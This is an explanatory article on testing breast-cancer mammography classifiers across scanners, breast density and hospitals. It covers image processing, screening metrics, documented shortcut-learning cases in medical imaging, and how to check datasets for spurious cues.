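# Testing breast cancer AI across breast density, scanners and hospitals

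## Mammograms, scanners, classifiers and what changes between hospitals

Mammography is X-ray imaging of the breast. Many countries offer breast screening, which means regular mammograms for women without symptoms, mostly from about age 50, to find cancers early. Worldwide, 2.3 million women were diagnosed with breast cancer in 2022, and the disease caused 670,000 deaths, according to Goldring, Cooke and colleagues (2026) in *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare*.

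A mammography classifier is software that estimates from the images how suspicious an examination looks. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which are programs with millions of adjustable numbers. The developer tunes these numbers on many past examinations with known outcomes until the program's output tracks those outcomes. Screening programmes have begun to adopt this software, which can support the radiologist (the doctor who reads the images), sort examinations into low and high risk, or replace a human reader (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026, *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output*).

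The developer's mammograms come from particular hospitals, and other hospitals have different X-ray machines and patients. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it processes in use. It can turn an excellent classifier into a mediocre one.

### The screening examination

In a standard examination, the radiographer, who operates the machine, takes two images of each breast. A paddle presses the breast flat against a support, which reduces the radiation needed and makes lumps easier to see. In the craniocaudal (CC) view, the X-rays pass through the breast from top to bottom. In the mediolateral oblique (MLO) view, they pass through at a slant, from the middle of the chest outwards. Cancers often show better on the CC view, but the MLO view includes more of the breast. Taking both views also reduces false alarms, because normal tissue that overlaps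 in one view usually separates in the other.

Some women have more or fewer than four images. Very large breasts need several exposures each, some women have had a mastectomy, and others stop after one breast because the compression hurts. Goldring and colleagues found exactly four images for 36,862 of 39,890 women from six UK screening centres. A classifier that expects four inputs cannot handle the other 7.6% without extra work.

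An ordinary 2D digital mammogram flattens the breast into a single picture, so tissue at different depths overlaps. *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system for breast cancer* (Riveira-Martin, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2023) lists this overlap among the main limits of screening. Tomosynthesis reduces it. The X-ray tube moves through a short arc, taking a series of low-dose exposures, and software reconstructs them into a stack of thin slices. Software can then merge the slices into a synthetic 2D image, which resembles an ordinary mammogram but needs no separate X-ray exposure.

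The American College of Radiology (ACR) publishes BI-RADS, a standard vocabulary for breast imaging reports. The 2025 edition (ACR, 2025) illustrates all three kinds of image and allows a radiologist to identify a mass from one tomosynthesis view, where the previous edition required two. US facilities with tomosynthesis also have 2D digital mammography, according to the FDA's *MQSA National Statistics*, so a single hospital's archive can contain more than one kind of image. The different kinds are different inputs to a classifier, even when they show the same breast on the same day.

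### Breast density and masking

A breast consists mainly of fat and fibroglandular tissue, meaning the milk glands and ducts with the fibrous tissue around them. Fat lets most X-rays through and looks dark on a mammogram. Fibroglandular tissue absorbs more and looks white. Breast density is the share of the breast that is fibroglandular, and radiologists commonly grade it from A to D. The ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) defines A as almost entirely fatty, B as having scattered areas of density, C as "heterogeneously dense, which may obscure small masses", and D as extremely dense, "which lowers the sensitivity of mammography".

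The warnings attached to density categories C and D describe masking. A tumour absorbs X-rays about as strongly as glandular tissue does, so both look nearly the same white. A tumour that stands out against fat can therefore disappear in a dense breast. Density is also associated with a higher risk of breast cancer (Hickman, Gomes and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers*), so the women whose cancers are hardest to see are also more likely to have one. A classifier works from the same pixels as the radiologist, so masking can make it miss cancers too.

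Breast density tends to fall after the menopause, and hormone replacement therapy also changes it. Radiologists disagree with one another about density grades, and with their own earlier readings. The 2025 edition of BI-RADS keeps the four grades but puts more weight on the densest region and less on the overall share of dense tissue, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), so the same breast could receive a different grade under the new edition. Some software instead estimates density as a percentage of breast volume. In the UK sample of Hickman and colleagues, the densest quarter of women started at 9.37% on that scale.

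### From X-ray to score

Two scanners can produce different pixels for the same breast at almost every step between the X-ray tube and the classifier.

Differences between mammograms start with the exposure. Most compressed breasts are between 20 and 100 mm thick. A thicker breast needs a longer exposure and higher-energy X-rays, which reduce the contrast between tissues. The machine ends the exposure when the detector has received enough signal, and on some machines the hospital can set that amount. In the UK audit by Mackenzie and colleagues, Siemens machines ran at 80% to 150% of the vendor's standard dose, and only about a third used the standard. A higher dose makes the image less noisy, but the longer exposure gives the breast more time to move. The image also depends on the shape of the paddle that compresses the breast and on the anti-scatter grid, which keeps stray X-rays off the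 detector. Hologic, another vendor, changed its grid design between models.

The X-rays then reach the detector. Hologic and Siemens machines use amorphous selenium, which turns X-rays directly into electric charge, with pixels 70 micrometres wide. GE machines use caesium iodide, which turns X-rays into light first, with pixels 100 micrometres wide. An 18 by 24 cm field is about 2,570 by 3,430 pixels on the selenium detector and 1,800 by 2,400 on the caesium iodide one. A speck of calcium half a millimetre across, which can be an early sign of cancer, is about seven pixels wide on selenium and five on caesium iodide.

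The machine corrects for faulty detector elements and uneven sensitivity to produce a raw image, which the industry labels "for processing". This image contains far more brightness levels than the human eye can distinguish. The vendor's software therefore compresses the range, adjusts the contrast, sharpens edges and suppresses noise to produce the "for presentation" image that radiologists read. AI developers generally use these processed images too, because hospitals rarely keep the raw ones.

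Each vendor's processing is proprietary and exists in many versions. Mackenzie and colleagues collected file data for 498 UK machines, recorded between January 2023 and February 2024. They found seven scanner models, each with two to seven versions of the workstation software and three to ten versions or settings of the image processing. Five screening units used Fujifilm machines, and no two had the same settings. One centre with Siemens equipment had processing that carried its own name. The researchers read the settings from file headers and did not run any AI, so their audit shows how much the software and settings vary but not how much that variation affects a given classifier.

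The hospital then stores the image as a DICOM file, the international standard format for medical images, with a header that records the scanner, the software version and many of the settings. The meaning of a pixel value can differ between files. In raw images, values rise with the amount of X-ray that got through, so dense tissue has low values. In processed images, dense tissue usually has high values and appears bright. *Improving Lesion Volume Measurements on Digital Mammograms* (2023) describes processed files that hold 12-bit whole numbers, from 0 to 4,095, and inverts them to resemble raw images. In *Improving the generalization of deep learning models in the segmentation of mammography* (2025), images from IMS Giotto and Planmed machines needed an extra step because their files contain inverted values.

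The developer's code has to resize each mammogram before the network can use it. Pan, Durak and colleagues (2026), in *BreastMammo and DenseMammo*, shrink each image to a square of 224 or 512 pixels, flip the right breasts so that all breasts face the same way, and combine the features the network extracts from the CC and MLO views. If an image is 24 cm across, each pixel covers almost half a millimetre at 512 pixels and more than a millimetre at 224. The higher resolution improved their density grading only a little, and grading depends on broad patterns. A calcium speck under half a millimetre is much more likely than those patterns to be lost when the image is shrunk.

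The last step before the network is normalisation, which brings pixel values onto a common scale and can strongly affect the result. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Harmonize Cross-vendor X-ray Images by Non-linear Image Dynamics Correction*, trained a density classifier on Hologic images and tested it on images from a GE Senograph. They measured performance by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. When they scaled each image by its full range of values, the AUC was 0.52. When they first cut the values to the display window, the range of brightness set for viewing, the AUC on the same images was 0.80. Scaling by the full range had left the breast in a narrow band of values, so it looked flat and grey. Unlike computed tomography, mammography has no fixed physical scale for pixel values, and radiologists often adjust the display window by hand. The test set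 held fewer than 350 images and the task was density rather than cancer, so the size of the gap matters more than the exact figures.

The network finally turns the pixels into an AI score. *Early Results of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer* describes a commercial product that the Israeli health organisation Clalit has used since January 2021. The product gives each examination a score and assigns it to one of four risk groups. To act on a score, the screening service needs a decision threshold, the score at or above which the software flags the examination.

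### Measuring performance in 10,000 women

A hypothetical screening programme examines 10,000 women, 80 of whom have breast cancer. A classifier gives each woman a score of 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 (real scales are finer), and the programme calls back everyone who scores 40 or more.

| AI score | Women with cancer | Women without cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 96 |
| 40 | 24 | 400 |
| 30 | 8 | 992 |
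| 20 | 4 | 2,976 |
| 10 | 4 | 5,456 |
| Total | 80 | 9,920 |

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the classifier flags, here 64 of 80, or 80%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it does not flag, here 9,424 of 9,920, or 95%. The recall rate is the share of all screened women called back for further tests, here 560 of 10,000 (64 with cancer and 496 without), or 5.6%. The cancer detection rate is the number of cancers found per 1,000 examinations, here 6.4. The positive predictive value is the share of women called back who have cancer, here 64 of 560, or 11%.

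All of these figures depend on the threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen woman with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen woman without it, counting ties as half. The table gives 80 × 9,920 = 793,600 pairs of one woman with cancer and one without. The woman with cancer scores higher in 708,416 pairs and ties in 55,104, so the AUC is (708,416 + 55,104 / 2) / 793,600, or 0.93.

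Calculating any of this requires a rule for deciding who really had cancer. That is easy in an invented population, where we choose who has it. In the UK, nobody can confirm that a normal result was right until the woman returns for her next screen three years later.

Suppose a software update makes a scanner's images slightly sharper, which raises every score by 10 points, while the threshold stays at 40. A woman who used to score 30 now scores 40 and gets called back. The second table shows this case and the opposite one, in which every score falls by 10.

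| | Original scores | 10 points higher | 10 points lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 90% | 50% |
| Specificity | 95% | 85% | 99% |
| Recall rate | 5.6% | 15.6% | 1.4% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 4.0 |

The AUC cannot change, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If *c* is the score of a woman with cancer, *h* the score of a woman without it, and *k* any constant, then *c* + *k* is greater than *h* + *k* exactly when *c* is greater than *h*. The same holds for any change that keeps all the women in the same order. But the screening service has to find appointments for almost three times as many women if the scores rise, or misses half of the cancers if they fall. Something like the first case has happened in practice. Mackenzie and colleagues cite a retrospective study in which a scanner software upgrade, with effects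 hardly visible to the human eye, made an AI system recall about four times as many cases until the researchers reset its threshold.

Pooling scanners can hide a shift in scores almost as well. Suppose half of the 10,000 women are examined on a scanner with the original scores and half on one that adds 10 points, with cancer equally common in both halves. Because the two groups no longer share one scale, the AUC for all the women falls, but only from 0.93 to 0.92. The recall rate is 5.6% on the first scanner and 15.6% on the second.

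Real changes in the image seldom add the same constant to every woman's score, and some also change how the scores rank the women. Lu and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.52 with the badly scaled GE images, which is close to chance. Choosing a different threshold cannot fix this, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

### What changes from one hospital to the next

In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) classified differences between datasets by where they arise in the chain from body to image to label. Much of the later literature uses their terms, along with looser ones such as "domain shift".

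Acquisition shift is a change in how breasts are imaged. *Domain generalization in deep learning-based mass detection in mammography* (2022) lists two sources of it in mammography, different scanner manufacturers and different acquisition protocols. Mackenzie and colleagues show an example of this shift with almost nothing else changing. They compare two images of the same test object, made five months apart on the same Fujifilm machine at almost the same exposure. The software version and processing settings had changed in between, and the later image has more contrast.

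Population shift is a change in the women's age, breast density or ethnicity. Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, tested a classifier developed at Duke University on images from Emory University and from iCAD, a company that makes mammography software. Women aged 50 or under accounted for 17% of the images in the Duke test set and 30% at Emory. Younger women tend to have denser breasts.

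Cancer frequency is often the most obvious difference between sites, according to *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*. A clinic for women with symptoms sees far more cancers per thousand examinations than a screening centre does. Suppose the invented classifier is used where one woman in five has cancer, and its sensitivity stays at 80% and its specificity at 95%. Of 10,000 women, it now flags 1,600 with cancer and 400 without. The recall rate rises from 5.6% to 20%, and the share of flagged women who have cancer rises from 11% to 80%. The AUC is still 0.93, provided that the cancers look alike in both places. But a score that matches a woman's chance of having cancer in one clinic would be misleading in the other.

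One in five women in the UK dataset that Goldring and colleagues describe also had a malignant outcome, because they selected it to contain many cancers. Choices of this kind produce dataset bias, a systematic difference between a dataset and the population it is supposed to represent. The iCAD images are an extreme example. The company prepared them for cancer detection and outlined almost only cancers. Moffett and colleagues could use only outlined masses, and 447 of the 449 were malignant, which left too few benign masses for an AUC to mean much.

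These differences usually occur together. The scanners were 81% GE at Duke and all Hologic at Emory, where the women were younger and 26% of the images were malignant, compared with 46% at Duke. The labels also differed, which Castro and colleagues call annotation shift. A single specialist marked the masses at Duke, while several radiologists at Emory marked them during routine work and drew looser boxes. All three classifiers in the study had a lower AUC for malignancy at Emory, although the confidence intervals overlapped. Because all these factors differed at once, the comparison cannot show how much each one contributed to the lower AUC.

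Differences between scanners and between patients are also mixed together within a single national programme. In the UK data of Hickman and colleagues, women examined on Siemens machines were older on average (62.0 years, against 59.7 for Hologic and 59.4 for GE) and had thinner, denser breasts. If a classifier did worse on Siemens images, the cause could be the machine or the women. Vendors also adjust image processing to suit the radiologists at a site, so images vary with local preferences.

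When such differences line up with the diagnosis in the training data, a classifier can learn to rely on them instead of on signs of disease. Castro and colleagues describe prostate scans in which the research images come from a better scanner and mostly from younger men, so a model may treat image quality as a sign of risk. The same could happen in mammography if a dataset's cancer cases came from a referral hospital that used one vendor's machines and its healthy women came from a screening centre that used another's. A network could then separate the two groups quite well by recognising the vendor.

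Shortcut learning happens when a model relies on a cue that correlates with the label in its data but isn't a sign of disease. One such cue can be the tiny metal clip that doctors often leave in the breast after a biopsy to mark the spot, which appears bright white on later mammograms. If many of the cancer images in a collection were taken after the biopsy, the model can learn to associate the clip with cancer. But a woman who comes for routine screening with an undiscovered cancer has no clip at the tumour, so this cue can't help the model find it.

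## Documented cases of shortcut learning in medical images

The biopsy clip is one of many cues that a model can rely on instead of signs of the disease itself. The best-documented cases come from chest X-rays, hip X-rays, close-up images of skin and breast MRI. In these cases, researchers tried to work out which cue the model was using, and anyone testing a mammography classifier can repeat most of their tests.

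### How a shortcut forms

A shortcut starts with a link between a cue and the label in the training data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) traces such links to two sources. Some exist in the world. For example, waterbirds usually appear against water, so software meant to recognise them by their bodies can use the background instead. Others come from how people collect the data, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. Medical datasets easily acquire links of the second kind, because images of sick and healthy patients often come from different hospitals, departments or machines.

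Training then favours the cue if it is easier to learn than the disease. A simple cue that looks the same in every image is usually easier to learn than faint and variable signs of disease. The label records only whether pneumonia is present, so a network that gets the answer from a mark in the corner of the image does as well in training as one that gets it from the lungs. A large network can also memorise the few training images that break the pattern, so these exceptions do little to teach it the signs of disease.

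The developer usually tests the finished model on images held back from the same collection. These images contain the same link between the cue and the disease, so a model that uses the cue does well on them too. A held-back test set reveals overfitting, in which a network memorises its training images and does badly on any new ones, but it does not reveal a shortcut. A model that uses a shortcut scores worse only when it is tested on images in which the cue and the disease no longer go together.

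### Pneumonia and the hospital system

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the Indiana University network. The labels came from radiologists' reports. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Most of the Mount Sinai images were of inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department. Mount Sinai's labelling software also counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

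A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

A model could have reached much of the 0.931 without using any information from the lungs. When the researchers scored every image only by its hospital's pneumonia rate, the AUC was 0.861. AUC is the probability that a random image with pneumonia scores higher than a random image without it, counting ties as half. At the two hospitals' rates, about 92% of the test images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, but only about 20% of those without it did. The pneumonia image scores higher when it comes from Mount Sinai and the other comes from NIH, which has probability 0.92 × 0.80, or 0.736. The two images tie when they come from the same hospital, which has probability 0.92 × 0.20 + 0.08 × 0.80, or 0.248. The AUC is therefore 0.736 + 0.248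 / 2, or 0.86.

This score gives every image from the same hospital the same value, so it can't rank images within a hospital. The network's AUC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, so it did at least as well at Indiana as at either of the two hospitals it was trained on. The pooled AUC was misleading, and calculating the AUC separately for each hospital would have revealed the problem without outside data.

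To confirm the cause, the researchers built five training sets that differed only in how unevenly pneumonia was spread between the two hospitals. Every set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on held-back images from both | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
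| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

A wider gap between the hospitals raised the AUC on their own images and lowered it at Indiana. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so its AUCs are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the lowest one runs from 0.552 to 0.730.

A separate network, trained to identify the hospital, was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the token would not have hidden the hospital's identity, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 patches, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

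The same weakness existed within Mount Sinai. A network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors on 6,254 test images. Ward patients had pneumonia more often (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's files stored brightness values inverted, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images. A model developed for a single hospital can therefore still learn to treat the type of scanner as a sign of disease.

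### Hip fractures and the scanner

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, studied 23,602 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai system, 3% of which showed a fracture. They trained models to predict fracture and 19 facts about the patient and the hospital's procedures from the image, and every model did better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for predicting the scanner's model, 0.98 for its manufacturer, 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, and 0.78 for fracture.

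The hospital facts alone predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image brought no improvement. The image model might therefore have been recognising the circumstances of the X-ray instead of the broken bone. The researchers paired each of the 207 fracture images in the test set with an image of an unbroken hip, and matched the patients more closely in each successive test. The image model's AUC was 0.77 when the unbroken hips were chosen at random and 0.76 when they came from patients of the same age and sex. It fell to 0.67 when the patients were also similar in body mass index, pain and recent falls. When the scanner, the department and the other hospital facts matched too, it was 0.52, with a confidence interval (0.46 to 0.58) that includes 0.5, the value expected by chance.

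Matching patients doesn't remove the fractures, so a model that recognised them should have kept most of its score. Matching only on age and sex would not have revealed the problem.

A hip model from the University of Adelaide passed the same kind of test, with an AUC of 0.99 on both random and matched patients, although there were fewer recorded facts to match on. It had a much better chance of learning to recognise fractures than the model built by Badgeley and colleagues. The Adelaide team cropped each image to the hip joint and kept it at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. They also had twice as many training images, 12% of which showed a fracture. Badgeley and colleagues shrank the whole X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, summarised it in ten numbers and had only 572 fracture images for training. This comparison cannot separate the effects of these differences, but it fits the idea that a model relies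 on shortcuts when the disease is hard to learn.

The shortcut can also mislead a doctor who uses the model. A radiologist who knows that an elderly patient has just fallen may count those facts twice if the model's high score partly reflects them. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score with the patient's details as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that accounted for the overlap.

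### Ink around a mole

Dermatologists often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, examined how this ink affected a network approved as a medical device in Europe. The ink raised the network's melanoma scores for harmless moles, which significantly reduced its specificity, according to Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis* (2019). The network probably learned this link from its training images, where ink would appear more often around melanomas because doctors mark the moles that worry them. The equivalent in mammography is the small marker that a radiographer sticks on the skin over a lump.

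### COVID-19 and the source of the images

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a system from the same kind of data in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). The 408 images with COVID-19 all came from an online collection assembled from scientific papers and websites, and the 112,120 images without it all came from the NIH. A network could therefore use any difference between the two collections as a sign of COVID-19.

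The networks did well on held-back images but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers then trained on the Spanish images, where the patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same region, and performance was again high on internal images and low on external ones. Simpler models also showed this gap. The gap remained when the researchers counted only patients in whom a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. They checked this because the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and some infected patients have normal lungs on an X-ray, so different labels could have explained the gap.

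To identify the cues, the researchers made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also side markers, arrows and the edges of the image. When the researchers swapped the side markers between an image with COVID-19 and one without, the network's estimated odds of disease shifted with the marker, and by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone region up to the top edge of the image also raised the estimated odds, because patients in the two collections were positioned differently.

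Later work found further differences between cases and controls in this kind of data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that test whether a single image property, such as sharpness or contrast, can separate the two groups. Each of these properties separated them in COVIDx, a public dataset that computer scientists compiled, but neither did in three datasets that medical professionals curated. In *Label leakage through file headers*, Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026) found comparable flaws in some public mammography datasets.

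### Shortcuts planted on purpose

In the older cases, researchers had to work out the cue after the fact, but in *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) deliberately built it into the data. They used breast MRI scans from more than 900 patients at Duke University and trained networks to distinguish slices with a tumour from slices without one. In the training and validation data, every tumour slice came from a scanner with one magnetic field strength (1.5 or 3 tesla) and every tumour-free slice from a scanner with the other.

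Networks trained on MRI data in which field strength was linked to tumour had an accuracy of 0.99 on the validation data but 0.52 to 0.55 on 150 other patients, for whom the two were unrelated. Networks trained on ordinary random samples reached about 0.8 on the same test. The biased networks labelled all 1.5-tesla images as tumour and all 3-tesla images as healthy, although a person cannot see the difference between the field strengths. With a second shortcut, in which tumour slices faced up and the others faced down, validation accuracy was 1.00 and test accuracy was 0.52. Both results held in ten repetitions with different patients.

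Other cues lowered test accuracy much less, even though the researchers tied them to the label just as completely. With ethnicity or menopause status as the cue, accuracy was still 0.69 to 0.72, and with the type of surgery planned, it hardly changed. To become a shortcut, a cue must therefore be easy to read from the image as well as strongly linked to the label. The scanner's field strength was evidently easy to read.

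Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, planted shortcuts in training data to compare ways of stopping models from relying on them. In one task, models had to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) on chest X-rays, and the patient's sex predicted the diagnosis in 95% of the training images. The simplest method tested was rebalancing, which repeats the other 5% of images until they are as common as the rest.

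Feature disentanglement changes the network itself. The network summarises each image in two separate sets of numbers, *z*₁ for the diagnosis and *z*₂ for the cue. Training then minimises

classification error + *λ* · *D*(*z*₁, *z*₂),

where *D* measures how strongly the two sets depend on each other and *λ* sets the weight of this penalty. Müller and Berens tried three versions of *D*: distance correlation, an estimate of mutual information, and maximum mean discrepancy. They also tested adversarial training, in which a second classifier tries to recover the cue while the network learns to prevent it. The table gives the AUC for pleural effusion on a test set where sex and diagnosis were unrelated and on one where the link was the reverse of that in training.

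| Training method | Link removed | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.74 | 0.49 |

Rebalancing accounted for almost all of the improvement on the chest X-rays. Disentanglement added more on retinal scans, where the cue was an artificial noise pattern. With the link reversed, ordinary training gave an AUC of 0.74, rebalancing 0.90, and distance correlation with rebalancing 0.98. Mutual information did about as well (0.97), but on the chest X-rays it took 52 minutes to train, against 3 for distance correlation with rebalancing.

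Müller and Berens suggest that maximum mean discrepancy did poorly because it is sensitive to how the features are distributed. Another reason to doubt it is that it measures whether two sets of numbers have the same distribution, not whether one depends on the other. If *z*₂ were an exact copy of *z*₁, the discrepancy would be zero even though *z*₂ would depend entirely on *z*₁.

These remedies all require someone to know the cue and label it in every training image. A network may also start relying on another cue once training has suppressed the first. Rebalancing needs at least a few images that show the cue without the disease or the disease without the cue, and the COVID-19 collections had none.

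### Which test shows that a model uses a cue

The researchers exposed these shortcuts with four kinds of test, which answer different questions.

| Test | Example | What a bad result establishes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside hospital | Pneumonia model at Indiana | The model does worse there | The cause is unknown, and the outside hospital may share the cue |
| Test set balanced on the cue | Hip model on matched patients | Performance depended on the matched facts | Works only for cues that someone recorded |
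| Predicting the cue from the image | Scanner model from a hip X-ray | The cue is there to be learned | The diagnosis may not use it |
| Editing the cue | Swapped side markers | The score depends on the cue | Someone must know what to edit |

A model's performance can drop at an outside hospital for many reasons. Zech and colleagues also trained a network only on Mount Sinai images, so it could not have learned that one hospital has more pneumonia than another. Its AUC still fell from 0.802 at Mount Sinai to 0.717 on the NIH images, which came from different patients and machines and were labelled differently.

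Good results at an outside hospital don't prove that a model is safe either, because some shortcuts work across hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex in both of their datasets, so if COVID-19 were more common in the same sex in both, the networks' external performance could partly depend on recognising sex. Zech and colleagues give the example of chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A model that detects the tubes could pass an external test but miss a collapsed lung in an emergency patient who doesn't have a tube yet. Similarly, a mammography model that detects biopsy clips could miss cancers that haven't been biopsied yet.

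A balanced test set measures how much of a model's performance depends on the cue, but balancing means discarding images. Badgeley and colleagues went from 5,970 test images to 411 when they matched on all variables. Balancing can also understate the problem. In the chest X-ray experiment by Müller and Berens, the ordinary network had an AUC of 0.79 when the link between the cue and the label was removed, which could be mistaken for a mediocre result on a hard task. When the link was reversed, its AUC was 0.46, worse than guessing, which is much harder to explain without a shortcut.

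Predicting the cue from the image is easy and often gives dramatic figures, such as the AUC of 1.00 for the scanner model. But this only shows that the information is in the pixels. A stricter version, called probing, tests whether the diagnostic network's own internal numbers contain the cue, and even that doesn't prove that the diagnosis uses it. Suppose the last layer holds two numbers for each image, *d* for signs of disease and *c* for the scanner, and the score is

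score = *a* · *d* + *b* · *c*.

A probe can identify the scanner from a model's internal features even if the diagnosis doesn't use that information. To test whether it does, one has to change the scanner information, keep the disease information fixed and see whether the score changes.

In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) showed on chest X-rays that how easily a patient's sex can be recovered from a network can be a poor guide to how much the network relies on it for diagnosis. They trained one network to detect pleural effusion on 10,000 images, all but 50 of which followed a link between sex and diagnosis, and another on data without the link. A probe recovered the patient's sex from the first network with an AUC of 0.924 and from the second with 0.909. Yet the first network was right for only about 26% of the patients in its worst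 group, and the second did far better. With a different network design, balancing the data lowered the probe's AUC from 0.877 to 0.758, but sex was still detectable. Müller and Berens found a similar pattern in the retinal scans, where rebalancing largely restored diagnostic performance, but the noise pattern could still be read from the diagnostic features with 80% accuracy, compared with 84% before.

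Editing an image changes the cue directly, so it gives the strongest evidence that a network uses the cue. The test needs a control, such as the random patches used by DeGrave and colleagues, because any change to an image may affect a network's output. Editing works best for a cue with a definite location, such as a marker. A scanner affects the whole image, so a tester has to simulate a change of scanner instead of swapping a patch.

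Achara and colleagues developed OSCAR, a method that can help to find a cue whose location is unknown. It compares three networks: the one under test, one trained to predict the suspected cue, and one trained for the diagnosis on balanced data. For each network, the method divides the test images into regions, ranks the regions by their influence on the output and takes each region's median rank over all images. It then removes whatever the balanced network's ranking can explain from the other two rankings and correlates what is left. A high correlation means that the tested network relies on the same regions as the cue network, beyond what the diagnosis requires.

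On the chest X-rays with the strong link between sex and diagnosis, this correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network and the choice of regions. It fell towards zero as the researchers added training images that broke the link. The influential regions were scattered over the whole chest, which suggests the cue was diffuse. Reducing the influence of those regions barely helped. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 26% to 30% in one network and fell from 35% to 33% in the other. The evidence is correlational, and the method assumes that a given region shows roughly the same anatomy in every image. That assumption would be less reliable for mammograms, because breasts vary so much in size and shape.

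## Checking a mammography dataset for shortcuts before using it

Researchers found the shortcuts in the pneumonia and hip-fracture models only after training them. A tester can find many shortcuts earlier, because they come from how the dataset was assembled. The tester first checks where the positive and negative cases came from, then splits the data by patient, trains simple classifiers on information that cannot show disease, tries to predict which dataset each image came from, and looks for visible markers before deciding whether to use the dataset.

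### Where the positive and negative cases came from

The tester makes one list for the positive cases and one for the negative cases, each giving the hospital, the years, the scanner and its software, the file format, the reason for the exam and the rule used to assign the label. Anything that differs between the two lists is a possible shortcut. The worst case is when the positive and negative cases come from different sources, as in the COVID-19 collections.

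Suppose a hospital has 100 positive and 4,000 negative examinations, and a developer adds 900 positive ones from another dataset. A model that ignores the breast and calls every outside image positive finds 900 of the 1,000 positive examinations and raises no false alarms. Its AUC on this collection is 0.95, because 90% of the positive examinations outrank every negative one and the other 10% tie with them (0.90 + 0.10 / 2). When the model is used at the hospital, no image comes from outside, so every woman gets the same score and the AUC is 0.5.

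Developers may mix data like this because screening data contain few cancers. Two of the best-known public collections of biopsied lesions, CBIS-DDSM (scanned American film) and CMMD (the Chinese Mammography Database), include no healthy women, so the negative cases must come from another source.

Even two versions of the same collection can differ in how their files were converted. Hwang, Trivedi and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of multi-source data augmentation on performance of convolutional neural networks*, took positive cases from CBIS-DDSM and negative ones from DDSM, the older collection it is based on. CBIS-DDSM was already in DICOM format, but the researchers had to convert the DDSM files from an obsolete format themselves, so a network could learn traces of the conversion. They added these film images to digital training images from Emory University's EMBED dataset. The AUC on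 EMBED test images fell in all three networks, from 0.918 to 0.776, from 0.904 to 0.873 and from 0.870 to 0.860. Because the image type, the labels and the file conversion all changed together, the experiment cannot show which of them lowered the AUC.

Datasets can also differ in what "positive" means. Some label a breast by biopsy result and others by the radiologist's BI-RADS assessment category, which is separate from the density grade and runs from 1 (negative) to 5 (highly suggestive of cancer). *MammoClean* (Zafari, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two where both were available and found benign biopsies in category 5 and a few cancers in categories 1 and 2.

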